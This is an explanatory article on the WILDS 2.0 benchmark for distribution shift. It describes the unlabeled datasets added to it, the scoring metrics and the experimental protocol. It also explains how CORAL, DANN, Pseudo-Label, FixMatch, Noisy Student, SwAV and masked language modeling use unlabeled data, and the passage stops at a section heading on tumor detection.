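# Does unlabeled data help under distribution shift? The results of the WILDS 2.0 benchmark

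## What WILDS 2.0 added and how the comparison was run

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it later has to handle. Such shifts are common once a model is deployed, and they can greatly reduce its accuracy. One proposed remedy is to gather unlabeled examples from the new setting, since the model might learn enough from them to adjust. Raw photographs and comments are much cheaper to collect than correct labels.

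WILDS is a public benchmark, meaning a fixed set of datasets and scoring rules, for distribution shifts that occur in practice. For its second release, WILDS 2.0, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten datasets. Their paper, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, compares seven methods that learn from unlabeled examples with ordinary training, which uses only labeled ones. Most of the methods did no better than ordinary training. The only clear gains came on two image datasets, one of tumor slides and one of satellite photographs, and from two methods: Noisy Student, which trains a model on another model's predictions for the unlabeled images, and SwAV, which trains on the unlabeled images before the labeled ones.

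### A tumor detector in a new hospital

A model can be trained to detect breast cancer in lymph nodes using microscope images of thin, stained tissue slices, on which experts have marked the tumors pixel by pixel. The model receives small square patches of these images and predicts whether there is tumor tissue at the center. If all its training patches come from three hospitals, it learns how tumors look on those hospitals' slides. Another hospital may stain its tissue a little differently, use another scanner or see other patients. What counts as a tumor stays the same, but the colors differ, and the model makes more mistakes.

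Camelyon17, one of the WILDS datasets, reproduces this situation with five hospitals in the Netherlands. Three supply the training data, the fourth is used to choose settings, and the fifth is used for the final test. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021), the paper behind the benchmark's first release, reports that a model correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% of those from the fifth hospital. Half of the test patches contain tumor, so guessing would score 50%, and the model's lead over guessing fell by more than half at the fifth hospital.

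That model came out of standard training, which the field calls empirical risk minimization (ERM). The procedure looks for the model h with the smallest average loss over the n labeled training examples:

L(h) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its correct label and ℓ a penalty for bad predictions. The sum includes only the three training hospitals, so a cue that works in all of them, such as a certain shade of purple, lowers the loss just as well as a cue that would work everywhere.

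A model's in-distribution performance is its score on held-out data like the training data, and its out-of-distribution performance is its score on the benchmark's shifted test data. Koh and colleagues found a gap between the two on all ten datasets, from 7 percentage points for molecules to 36 for online comments. But they chose datasets that had such a gap and left out several realistic shifts that barely lowered performance, so the ten gaps don't show how often shifts hurt models.

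The shift doesn't always account for the whole gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and dense wheat is harder to count even for a model trained on it. To separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test data, Koh and colleagues trained models, where they could, on a mixture of data from the training and test distributions and scored them on the test distribution. WILDS 2.0 mostly uses a simpler comparison. For camera traps, tumors, land use and poverty, it takes the in-distribution score from held-out data in the training domains. For the two text datasets, it uses the average over everyone and compares that with the score for the worst-served group. Its in-distribution scores are therefore only a rough guide to the level a perfect remedy would reach.

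### Why add unlabeled data

WILDS 1.0, the original release, contained only labeled data. Each example in it has an input x, a label y and a domain d, the domain being a group of examples with a common origin, such as one hospital or one camera. Every domain has its own distribution P_d, and both the training and the test data are mixtures of these:

P_train = Σ q_d(train) · P_d and P_test = Σ q_d(test) · P_d

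A shift here is a change in the weights q. If the test domains had zero weight in training, as with the fifth hospital, the task is domain generalization. If they were present in training but perhaps rare, and the aim is to do well on each of them, the task involves a subpopulation shift. Some datasets combine the two.

No model can handle every possible shift, so the training data must include some information about what may change. In WILDS 1.0, domain labels provided this information. For example, a method could use labels showing which hospital each patch came from to search for cues that hold across all three hospitals. Koh and colleagues tested three methods that use domain labels, which generally did not improve on standard training. The clear exception was the dataset of online comments, where a method that focuses on the worst-performing group raised accuracy on that group from 56%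 to 70%.

In terms of the mixtures above, unlabeled data can show what x looks like in domains whose training weight is zero. For example, a few thousand slides from the fifth hospital reveal its staining colors even if nobody has marked the tumors. Koh and colleagues had already suggested that unlabeled data might help, and Sagawa and colleagues add that such data are easier to get than labels. Hospitals accumulate slides in the course of their normal work, but marking them takes a pathologist's time. A single camera trap, a motion-triggered camera for studying wildlife, can take 10,000 pictures in a month. Satellites photograph every country, but measuring a village's wealth means sending people to interview its households. Methods that use unlabeled data had already done well on shifts from photographs to sketches and from handwritten digits to street signs, but it was unclear whether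 they would do as well on shifts that nobody had constructed for the purpose.

### Four kinds of domain and eight datasets

WILDS 2.0 groups domains by how a method may use them. Source domains supply the labeled training data. Labels from validation domains may be used only to choose settings, and labels from target domains only for the final test. Extra domains have no labeled data. Unlabeled examples may come from any of the four types, depending on what a practitioner could realistically obtain, but they never overlap with the labeled examples. For example, the unlabeled patches from the fifth hospital come from different slides than the test patches.

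The table lists the eight datasets. For simplicity, Sagawa and colleagues used only one kind of unlabeled data per dataset in their experiments. They used target data for the six datasets that had it and data from extra domains for the other two.

| Dataset | Task | Domain | Metric | Unlabeled examples added | Unlabeled examples in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal species in a photo | Camera trap | Macro F1 | 819,120 | 819,120 (extra) |
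| Camelyon17 | Detect tumor tissue in a slide patch | Hospital | Average accuracy | 2,999,307 | 600,030 (target) |
| FMoW | Classify building or land use from a satellite image | Year and world region | Worst-region accuracy | 340,469 | 173,208 (target) |
| PovertyMap | Estimate an index of household assets from a satellite image | Country, urban or rural | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 261,396 | 55,275 (target) |
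| GlobalWheat | Draw boxes around wheat heads in a field photo | Photo session (place, time, sensor) | Accuracy averaged over sessions | 59,439 | 8,997 (target) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's results in 128 laboratory tests | Scaffold (structural family) | Average precision | 5,000,000 | 517,048 (target) |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Demographic groups mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 1,551,515 | 1,551,515 (extra) |
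| Amazon | Predict the star rating of a review | Reviewer | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 3,462,668 | 268,761 (target) |

The last column adds up to about 4 million examples, so the published results are based on a little over a quarter of the 14.5 million that the update made available. For OGB-MolPCBA and Amazon, the share is a tenth or less.

PovertyMap has five versions, each with a different split of its 23 African countries into source, validation and target. The table gives the target count for the first version. For GlobalWheat, the paper's overview lists 11 validation and 18 target sessions, but the session-by-session list in its appendix has 8 and 21. According to that list, the unlabeled target photos come from only nine of the target sessions, all in the United States and Mexico, and none come from the eleven Australian sessions or the Canadian one.

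WILDS 2.0 added no unlabeled data to two of the WILDS 1.0 datasets, Py150 and RxRx1. Py150 is a code-completion task in which the model predicts the next token in a program. The next token is always in the file, so unlabeled code does not exist. In RxRx1, the model predicts which genetic treatment a cell has received, and unlabeled images for that task are not typically available. The reason for excluding Py150 would also seem to rule out Amazon, since product reviews always come with star ratings, which are the labels. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge this but kept the dataset because unlabeled text is a common resource for sentiment analysis in general.

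### What the metrics measure

WILDS 2.0 uses the same metrics as WILDS 1.0, and several differ from ordinary accuracy in ways that affect how to read the results. Camera traps, for example, are scored by macro F1. Each species gets an F1 score that combines the share of the model's sightings of that species that are correct with the share of real sightings that the model finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

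On four datasets, the official metric measures performance on people or places for which the model does poorly, so a method can raise average performance without improving its official score. FMoW uses the lowest accuracy among five world regions. PovertyMap uses the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth in either urban or rural areas, whichever is lower. CivilComments uses the lowest accuracy among 16 overlapping groups, which consist of the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities. Amazon uses the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so the model does better for about nine in ten reviewers.

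For wheat, a predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with a true one, and the score is averaged over photo sessions so that sessions with many pictures don't dominate. For molecules, the measure is average precision, which is higher when a model ranks molecules that are active in a laboratory test above inactive ones.

### The protocol

Sagawa and colleagues held as much as possible fixed. They kept the labeled data and the model types of WILDS 1.0. The models were standard convolutional networks for most of the image tasks, a detection network for wheat, a graph network for molecules, and DistilBERT, a compact language model, for text. On each dataset, all the methods had the same labeled examples, and all except standard training also had the same unlabeled examples.

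Several of the methods depend on data augmentation, random changes to an input that should leave its label intact, such as flipping an image or altering its colors. Augmentation can help a model without any unlabeled data, so Sagawa and colleagues also applied it to the baseline, standard training, on the three image classification datasets and PovertyMap. They reported a second baseline without augmentation. A method's gain can be credited to the unlabeled data only if the method beats the stronger baseline.

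Not every method suits every task. For example, a method that works by guessing class labels has no direct counterpart when the task is to predict a number. The experiments cover 35 of the 56 possible pairings of seven methods with eight datasets, and no method ran on all eight datasets.

For each pairing, the team drew 10 random settings of the hyperparameters, the choices a person makes before training starts. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, over a hundredfold range. For most methods they also varied the ratio of unlabeled to labeled examples in a batch, which could be 3, 7 or 15 to 1. They kept the setting that scored best on the labeled validation domains and used the same score to decide when to stop training. In the hospital example, they chose the setting by its results at the fourth hospital and then tested the model at the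 fifth. They used no labels from the target, just as a developer might have labels from an additional hospital but not from the one where the model will work. For SwAV and the corresponding method for text, they tuned only the second stage, which trains on labeled data. They ran the first stage, on unlabeled data, with default settings because tuning it would have taken too much computation, with a single SwAV run needing about three days on four graphics processors.

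Methods with unlabeled data used about twice as much computation as standard training. On iWildCam, standard training makes 12 passes through the labeled photos. A method that uses three unlabeled photos for every labeled one makes 6 passes, but each pass takes four times as many batches, so the total number of batches doubles. At higher ratios the number of passes falls further, to 2 at 15 to 1. The extra computation favors these methods, but they train on each labeled photo fewer times.

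The comparison took more than 600 experiments and 7,000 hours of computing on V100 graphics processors. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues released *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* as a preprint in December 2021 and published it in 2022 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The two versions have the same dataset sizes, scores and tuning settings, and differ only in wording. For instance, the conference version omits a remark on why SwAV's poor result on poverty maps is surprising.

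### Reading the scores

Two training runs with the same settings rarely produce the same model, because chance affects the starting weights and the order of the examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore picked the best setting and then repeated each run 3 to 10 times, depending on the dataset. They report the mean over these repetitions, called replicates, with the standard deviation in parentheses to show how much single runs vary around the mean.

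The standard error measures how uncertain the mean is, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of replicates. The tumor detector of WILDS 1.0 had a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the new hospital, so the standard error would be 3.7 points with three replicates and 2.0 with ten. The standard error is the relevant measure for judging which of two methods is better on average, but the standard deviation matters more to a hospital that will train and use only one model. For that hospital, a method that reduces the scatter has some value even if the mean doesn't change.

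Neither figure covers all the uncertainty. On Camelyon17, the replicates use different random seeds but the same test hospital, so a small standard error doesn't show that performance would be similar at a hospital outside the dataset's five. On PovertyMap, each replicate uses a different split of the countries, so the spread reflects differences between countries as well as randomness in training.

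To help judge the results, the researchers also did fully labeled runs on iWildCam, FMoW, CivilComments and Amazon, where the "unlabeled" examples had labels that they had set aside. They restored these labels and applied standard training to these examples and the original labeled training data together, but not to the test examples. They used 10 random learning rates and the usual selection on validation domains. On iWildCam, they left out 108,452 photos of species that do not occur in the labeled training and test data, and doubled the computation because training took longer to converge.

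Sagawa and colleagues treat the fully labeled run as an informal ceiling for self-training, the family of methods in which a model trains on labels it has predicted itself, because the run shows what would happen if every predicted label were correct. If this run scores far above standard training, the added examples, correctly labeled, contain a good deal that the model could use. If the lead is small, even perfect predictions would have changed little, and a method's failure on that dataset is weak evidence against the method. The ceiling does not strictly apply to SwAV, which does not work by predicting labels. Even the best possible use of unlabeled data could also fall well short of the fully labeled score, because true labels add information that may not be recoverable from the images or texts alone.

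## The seven methods and how each uses unlabeled data

All seven methods learn from the labeled examples in much the same way as standard training, and they differ in what they do with the unlabeled ones. Five of them (CORAL, DANN, Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student) train on both kinds of data together and add a second term to the loss:

L(h) = L_lab(h) + λ · L_unl(h)

The first term is the average loss of standard training. The second term, weighted by λ, does not use true labels. The other two methods, SwAV and masked language modeling, first train on the unlabeled data with an artificial task, then train on the labeled data.

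Some of the methods act on the features that a model computes before it makes a prediction. A featurizer f turns an input x into these features, which are a list of numbers, and a head g turns them into a prediction, so the full model is h(x) = g(f(x)). For a tissue patch, one feature might depend on the shade of the stain and another on the size of the cell nuclei.

### Weak and strong augmentation

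Sagawa and colleagues used augmentation at two strengths on the image classification datasets and PovertyMap. Weak augmentation only flips the image left to right at random. Strong augmentation also does this, then applies two random operations from a pool that includes changes to brightness, contrast, color and sharpness as well as rotation, shearing and shifting. It then blanks out part of the image, a step called Cutout. The satellite images in PovertyMap have seven channels instead of the usual three, so the team used a separate pool of operations for them and changed colors only in the red, green and blue channels.

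Every method, like the stronger of the two baselines, trains on strongly augmented versions of the labeled images. L_lab is therefore the standard training loss with each xᵢ replaced by an augmented version.

This differs from the original papers, in which CORAL and DANN did not require augmentation, Pseudo-Label used none, and FixMatch applied only weak augmentation to labeled images. The change makes the comparison between the methods and the baseline fairer. It also slightly raised FixMatch's accuracy on DomainNet, an older benchmark where most of these methods beat standard training.

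Sagawa and colleagues used no augmentation on the other four datasets, where suitable changes are harder to find. The labels for the wheat photos are boxes around the wheat heads, so shifting a photo would mean shifting its labels too. Augmentations for molecular graphs are not well developed, and those for text are less standard than those for images.

### Domain-invariant training

CORAL and DANN are forms of domain-invariant training, which penalizes differences between the model's features for labeled and unlabeled data. The idea is that if slides from a new hospital produce the same range of features as slides from the old hospitals, a head that works on the old slides should also work on the new ones.

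The theoretical motivation comes from Ben-David and colleagues, who studied in papers of 2006 and 2010 when a classifier trained in one domain will do well in another. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, restate their bound for a task with two classes. Without the terms for sampling error, which shrink as the datasets grow, it is:

target error ≤ source error + d + β

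The errors are the shares of examples that a classifier gets wrong. The divergence d measures how well some classifier η from a chosen family H can tell the two sets of inputs apart:

d = 2 · max over η in H of |P_source(η(x) = 1) − P_target(η(x) = 1)|

To estimate d, one can train a classifier to predict whether an input comes from the source or the target. If its error rate is ε, then d is about 2(1 − 2ε). This gives 0 for a classifier that does no better than guessing (ε = 0.5) and 1.6 for one that is wrong in only 10% of cases. An error rate can't exceed 1, so with d at 1.6 the bound guarantees nothing. For large shifts, the bound therefore can't be used to predict the target error, but it still suggests training the model to make the two sets harder to tell apart.

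The last term, β, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family can reach on both domains. Measuring it requires target labels. It also limits what alignment can do, because β depends on the features the classifier receives. Training that makes the two domains' features more alike lowers d but can raise β.

Suppose that half of the labeled photos show an animal but only a fifth of the unlabeled ones do. If the two sets of features have the same distribution, any head will predict "animal" equally often in both. A head that makes no mistakes on the labeled photos will therefore predict "animal" for half of the unlabeled ones, and at least 30% of its predictions there will be wrong. Domain-invariant training thus works best when there is little label-proportion shift, a difference between two datasets in how common each class is. It also requires the aligned features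 to match class by class, with unlabeled animal photos ending up near labeled animal photos, and the penalty does not enforce this.

#### CORAL

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares simple statistics of the features. In each training batch, it computes the mean of every feature and the covariance of every pair of features, which measures how the two vary together. It does this separately for the labeled and the unlabeled examples and penalizes the differences:

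L_unl = ‖μ_lab − μ_unl‖² + ‖C_lab − C_unl‖²

μ is the list of means and C is the table of covariances. Each term is a sum of squared differences. If a feature that responds to purple averages 0.5 on the labeled slides and 0.8 on the unlabeled ones, it adds 0.09 to the first term. Training can reduce this amount by making the feature less sensitive to the stain.

*Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) penalizes only differences in covariance and divides the sum by 4d², where d is the number of features. Sagawa and colleagues also penalize differences in means, following the code of an earlier benchmark, and their formula has no such divisor, so the penalty weights (λ) in the two papers are not comparable. They searched for λ between 0.1 and 10, while Sun and Saenko chose it so that the penalty and the classification loss were about equal at the end of training.

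Sun and Saenko point out that the penalty is useless without the classification loss, because a network could reduce the penalty to zero by mapping every image to the same point, which would make classification impossible. They also trained a network without the penalty, using photos of office objects from an online shop as the source and webcam photos as the target. The distance between the two sets of covariances grew to at least 100 times what it was with the penalty, because fine-tuning on labeled images alone made the features increasingly specific to those images.

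CORAL can't distinguish between two sets of features that have the same means and covariances but differ in other ways. For example, a feature that is −1 or 1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as one that follows a standard normal distribution. The chapter *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) lists this as a limitation, though it reports that the method works fairly well in practice.

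#### DANN

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) replace the fixed statistics with a second network, the discriminator h_d. It receives the features of an example and predicts whether the example is labeled or unlabeled. Its loss is the sum of its average losses on the two groups:

L(h_d) = average of ℓ(h_d(f(x)), 1) over labeled x + average of ℓ(h_d(f(x)), 0) over unlabeled x

Two opposed objectives then run at the same time. The discriminator's weights change so as to lower L(h_d), while the weights of the featurizer and head change so as to lower

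L_lab(h) − λ · L(h_d)

Because of the minus sign, the featurizer's loss falls when the discriminator's rises. Suppose the discriminator gives the correct group a probability of 0.9 for every example. Its loss is −2 ln 0.9, or 0.21. If the features change so that this probability is always 0.5, the discriminator's loss rises to −2 ln 0.5, or 1.39, and with λ = 1 the featurizer's total loss drops by 1.18. A discriminator that does no better than chance corresponds to a divergence of zero in the Ben-David bound, at least for the kinds of differences it can detect. DANN can therefore detect differences in shape that CORAL misses.

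Ganin and colleagues implemented this with a gradient reversal layer between the featurizer and the discriminator. The layer passes features forward unchanged. During backpropagation, which computes how each weight should change, it multiplies the gradient passing through it by −1. The discriminator therefore learns normally, while the reversed gradient pushes the featurizer to make the discriminator's task harder.

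One illustration of DANN uses points in a plane that form two interlocking half-moons, one for each class. The unlabeled target points form the same figure rotated by 35 degrees. A small standard network fit the original points but misclassified some of the rotated ones. DANN, with the same architecture, classified both sets perfectly. This is a favorable case, since the classes are equally common in both domains and the shift is a modest rotation.

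Because the two networks have opposed objectives, their relative learning speed is another setting to choose. Ganin and colleagues used one learning rate for all parts of the model. Sagawa and colleagues used separate rates for the featurizer, head and discriminator, and set the featurizer's to a tenth of the head's. As with CORAL, they searched for λ between 0.1 and 10.

In WILDS 2.0, both methods treat all labeled data as one group and all unlabeled data as another, without using the domain labels. The version of CORAL that Koh and colleagues tested in WILDS 1.0 used no unlabeled data and compared the source domains with one another.

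### Self-training

Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student train the model on its own predictions, or on those of an earlier model. In the form that Sagawa and colleagues used for classification, the pseudo-label ỹ is the class with the highest predicted probability. The loss on m unlabeled examples is:

L_unl(h) = (1/m) · Σ kⱼ · ℓ(h(A(xⱼ)), ỹⱼ)

A is an augmentation, and kⱼ is 1 if the method keeps example j and 0 if it discards it. For classification, ℓ is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the pseudo-label, so the loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

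All three methods need the pseudo-labels to be right often enough, which is reasonable to assume when the labeled and unlabeled data have the same distribution but doubtful under a shift. For example, a model that has learned to associate dark purple with tumors will mislabel normal tissue from a hospital with a darker stain, and training on those labels strengthens the mistake. But if the model is already right on most of the new hospital's slides, training on the correct pseudo-labels can help it learn what tumors look like in those slides and classify the harder patches.

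#### Pseudo-Label

Lee proposed Pseudo-Label in 2013. At each training step, the current model predicts a class for every unlabeled example in the batch, and that class is immediately used as the example's pseudo-label. WILDS 2.0 keeps an example only if the highest predicted probability reaches a threshold τ, chosen between 0.7 and 0.95. It added this threshold to make the comparison with FixMatch fairer, since FixMatch also has one. The pseudo-label and the prediction trained to match it both come from a strongly augmented image.

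Early in training, most pseudo-labels are wrong, so the weight on the unlabeled loss starts at zero and rises in a straight line until 40% of the way through:

λ(t) = λ · min(t / 0.4T, 1)

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and the final weight λ is 1. After 20% of training, for example, the unlabeled loss has a weight of 0.5.

#### FixMatch

FixMatch makes two versions of each unlabeled image, one lightly changed (weakly augmented) and one heavily changed (strongly augmented). The current model predicts a class from the lightly changed version, and training adjusts the model to predict the same class from the heavily changed one. Rewarding equal predictions for different versions of an input is called consistency regularization. FixMatch assumes that the model is more reliable on the lightly changed image and that the heavy changes don't alter the true label.

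In the original *FixMatch* paper (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), the method keeps an image only if the model is confident about the weakly augmented version, with a default threshold of 0.95. Sagawa and colleagues' formula applies this test to the strongly augmented version instead. That may be a notation error, since they say they changed only how the method treats labeled images.

FixMatch keeps the weight on the unlabeled loss constant at 1. It does not need to increase this weight during training because the model is rarely confident early on, so few images pass the confidence test at first and more pass as training continues.

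Sohn and colleagues tested how much the two strengths of augmentation matter on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, using only 250 labels. When they used strong augmentation for the pseudo-labels too, training broke down early. With weak augmentation on both sides, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The full method misclassified about 5% of the test images, compared with about 50% for pseudo-labeling without the two strengths. Low thresholds also led to more errors, which suggests that the accuracy of pseudo-labels matters more than their number. The labeled and unlabeled photos in all these experiments came from the same collection, so the results don't show how well the method works under a shift.

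#### Noisy Student

Noisy Student separates labeling from training, because a model that has just started to learn produces poor labels. It works in these steps:

1. Train a teacher on the labeled data until it stops improving.
2. Let the teacher predict a class for every unlabeled example, and fix these pseudo-labels.
3. Train a student on the labeled and pseudo-labeled data together, with noise.
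4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat from step 2.

In WILDS 2.0, the first teacher is the model from standard training with augmentation, and the cycle runs twice. The teacher labels weakly augmented images, while the student trains on strongly augmented ones. The student also has dropout before its last layer, which randomly switches off half of the features in each step. It therefore has to match the teacher's labels with less information than the teacher had, and it can't rely on a single cue that the noise may remove.

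The original method, described in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019), was more elaborate. Its students were at least as large as their teachers, its best model came from three rounds, and it added stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random. Sagawa and colleagues left out stochastic depth for simplicity.

The pseudo-labels also differ. Xie and colleagues mostly used soft pseudo-labels, which keep the teacher's probabilities for all classes, and found them slightly better than hard ones when the unlabeled images were unlike the labeled ones. WILDS 2.0 uses hard pseudo-labels, although its unlabeled images are unlike the labeled ones by design. Xie and colleagues also dropped images on which the teacher's confidence was 0.3 or lower, and balanced the number of images per class. WILDS 2.0 has no confidence filter for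 Noisy Student. A filter might not have helped, because Xie and colleagues wanted to remove images from outside the original domain, and in WILDS the model has to learn about those images.

"Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification" gave some reason to expect gains under a shift. The method used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos in everyday categories, and 300 million unlabeled photos from elsewhere. With Noisy Student, the accuracy of the paper's largest network rose from 49.6% to 83.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of photos chosen because models tend to get them wrong.

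#### One photo in all three methods

Take an unlabeled camera-trap photo that could show an antelope, a pig or a leopard, and set the threshold at 0.9. Suppose the model's predicted probabilities are:

| Version of the photo | Antelope | Pig | Leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly augmented | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Strongly augmented | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

For simplicity, we assume these numbers apply to the current model in Pseudo-Label and FixMatch. In Noisy Student, we assume they apply to the teacher on the weakly augmented version and to the student on the strongly augmented version.

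Pseudo-Label uses only the strongly augmented version. The top class is "antelope", but its probability of 0.60 is below the threshold of 0.9, so the method discards the photo for this step and the loss is 0. If the model had given "antelope" 0.92 on this version, the loss would have been −ln 0.92, or 0.08. At 20% of the way through training, when the weight is one half, it would have been only 0.04. The loss on a photo that passes the threshold is never more than −ln 0.9, or 0.11, because the label comes from the same prediction it is compared with. Pseudo-Label therefore mainly makes confident predictions a little more confident.

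FixMatch takes the label from the weakly augmented version. At 0.92, "antelope" passes the test and becomes the pseudo-label. The loss on the strongly augmented version is −ln 0.60, or 0.51, so training pushes the model to recognize the antelope despite the altered colors and the missing patch. (If the confidence test used the strongly augmented version, as in the formula of Sagawa and colleagues, the method would discard this photo.)

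Noisy Student produces the same pseudo-label and the same loss of 0.51, but it doesn't apply a confidence threshold. If the teacher's probabilities were 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the pseudo-label would still be "antelope" and would count in full, whereas FixMatch would leave the photo out of the loss. Soft pseudo-labels would instead train the student on the probabilities themselves, including the 0.40 for "pig".

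If the animal is really a pig, FixMatch and Noisy Student both train the model on a wrong label. FixMatch makes a new prediction each time the photo comes up, so the label can improve during training, but it can also get worse as the model trains on its own errors. Noisy Student keeps the same label until the next round, though the student may still learn to classify such photos correctly if most of the other labels are right.

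### Self-supervised pretraining

SwAV and masked language modeling train a model on a task whose answers come from the unlabeled data itself. The features it learns are meant to be useful for the real task too. Neither method predicts the real labels of the unlabeled data, which avoids the risk of wrong pseudo-labels, but how well they work depends on how closely the two tasks are related.

#### SwAV

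The made-up task in SwAV is to recognize that two altered versions of an image belong together. Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, do this by sorting images into clusters. The method learns K prototypes, which are vectors that act as the centers of the clusters. Each training step has four parts:

1. Make several versions of each image by random cropping, flipping, recoloring and blurring.
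2. Turn each version into a feature vector z of length 1.
3. Assign the version to the prototypes. The result is its code q, a list of K shares that add up to 1.
4. Predict the code of one version from the features of another, and vice versa.

For two versions s and t, the loss is:

L = ℓ(z_t, q_s) + ℓ(z_s, q_t), with ℓ(z_t, q_s) = −Σ q_s(k) · ln p_t(k)

Here p_t(k) is the predicted share for prototype k, which increases as z_t becomes more similar to that prototype. Suppose there are three prototypes and one crop of a satellite image has the code (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the prediction from another crop is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), this half of the loss is 0.68. If the prediction is instead (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), this half is 2.04, and training moves the representations of the two crops closer together.

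A model could make all its predictions correct by assigning every image to the same prototype. To prevent this, Caron and colleagues require each batch to be divided equally among the prototypes. With 60 images and 20 prototypes, for example, each prototype must receive three images' worth of assignments. The algorithm starts from the similarities between images and prototypes and rescales them, alternating between images and prototypes, until each has the correct share. Three rounds are enough in practice.

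The method takes two large crops of each image and several small, low-resolution ones. It assigns codes only to the large crops, because a small crop often shows too little to be assigned one reliably. The model must also predict these codes from the small crops' features, so it learns to connect details with the whole scene. On ImageNet, the extra crops improved several self-supervised methods by 2 to 4 percentage points.

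Caron and colleagues also tested how well the pretrained network performs with few labels. After fine-tuning with 1% of ImageNet's labels, it classified 53.9% of the test photos correctly, compared with 25.4% for a network trained on those labels alone. Here too, the labeled and unlabeled images came from the same source.

SwAV can help under a distribution shift if it learns similar features for images of the same class from different domains. Random recoloring makes this more likely when the domains differ mainly in color, because the model is trained to give the same code to a patch in different shades. However, the loss has no term that compares domains, and pretraining in WILDS 2.0 uses only the unlabeled data.

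Sagawa and colleagues used the public SwAV code with a few changes advised by its developers. They set the number of prototypes to about ten times the number of classes, or about 20 for tumor detection. For poverty mapping, which has no classes, they used 1,000 because training was more stable than with 10 or 100. They trained for up to 400 passes through the unlabeled images but stopped early when the loss no longer fell noticeably.

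#### Masked language modeling

For text, the made-up task is to fill in missing words. *BERT* (2018) popularized this approach, called masked language modeling. It selects 15% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text at random, and the model has to predict them from the rest. In "The pound is the currency of the UK", for instance, the model might have to predict "pound", which requires some knowledge of the world, and "of", which requires grammar.

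The method replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a mask token, replaces 10% with random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. If 15 tokens are selected in a 100-token comment, an average of 12 are masked, 1.5 are replaced with random tokens and 1.5 are unchanged. The loss includes only the selected tokens, so each text provides fewer predictions to learn from than if the model had to predict every token.

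The assumption is that a model trained on many online comments or product reviews will handle their vocabulary and style better, and will therefore rely less on labels. The size of the benefit depends on the model's earlier training. DistilBERT, the starting point for both text datasets, was already pretrained extensively on general text. Sagawa and colleagues continued the pretraining for 1,000 steps of 8,192 texts each, which is about 5 passes through the unlabeled comments in CivilComments and about 30 through the unlabeled target reviews in Amazon.

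#### Where pretraining fits in

Pretraining on the unlabeled data comes between the initial weights and the training on labels. For land use, the full sequence with SwAV is:

1. Start with a network that has already learned to classify ImageNet photos.
2. Continue its training with SwAV on unlabeled satellite images from the target years.
3. Attach a new head and fine-tune the whole model on labeled images from the source years.
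4. Test it on labeled images from the target years.

Standard training skips step 2. For text, masked language modeling replaces SwAV in step 2, and the initial model is DistilBERT. Fine-tuning is the same as standard training, including the strong augmentation of labeled images.

Tumor detection is an exception, because its models don't start with ImageNet weights. The SwAV model has no other pretraining and the baseline has none at all, so a gain from SwAV could come from pretraining in general as well as from training on images from the target hospital.

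### How the batches differ

The methods also differ in how they apply batch normalization, which many image networks use to rescale each feature according to its mean and spread in the current batch. CORAL, DANN and Pseudo-Label normalize labeled and unlabeled images together, so the unlabeled images influence how the network processes the labeled ones. FixMatch normalizes the labeled images together with the strongly augmented unlabeled ones, but handles the weakly augmented ones separately. Noisy Student and SwAV keep labeled and unlabeled images apart. These differences could affect the results when labeled and unlabeled images have very different colors, and the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the loss functions.

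### Which method ran on which dataset

The table shows the 35 combinations that Sagawa and colleagues tested. "Masked LM" stands for masked language modeling.

| Dataset | Augmentation | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | SwAV | Masked LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Camelyon17 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
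| FMoW | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| PovertyMap | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| GlobalWheat | no | – | – | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | no | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| CivilComments | no | – | – | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| Amazon | no | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | yes |

FixMatch and SwAV require data augmentation, which restricts them to the first four datasets. Noisy Student ran without augmentation on the wheat and molecule datasets, so dropout was the student's only source of noise. Pseudo-Label doesn't require augmentation, but without it the model trains on its own prediction for the unchanged input.

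CORAL and DANN are missing for wheat because they are hard to adapt to locating many objects in one image. They are also missing for CivilComments because its labeled and unlabeled comments come from the same distribution, so there is no difference for them to remove.

The benchmark includes results for FixMatch and Noisy Student on PovertyMap, where the model predicts a number, but not for Pseudo-Label. A predicted number can serve as a pseudo-label, but it comes without a probability, so FixMatch's confidence test has no obvious equivalent. The PovertyMap version of FixMatch therefore follows the method Sohn and colleagues designed for classification less closely.

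## Tumor detection in a new hospital: the largest gain

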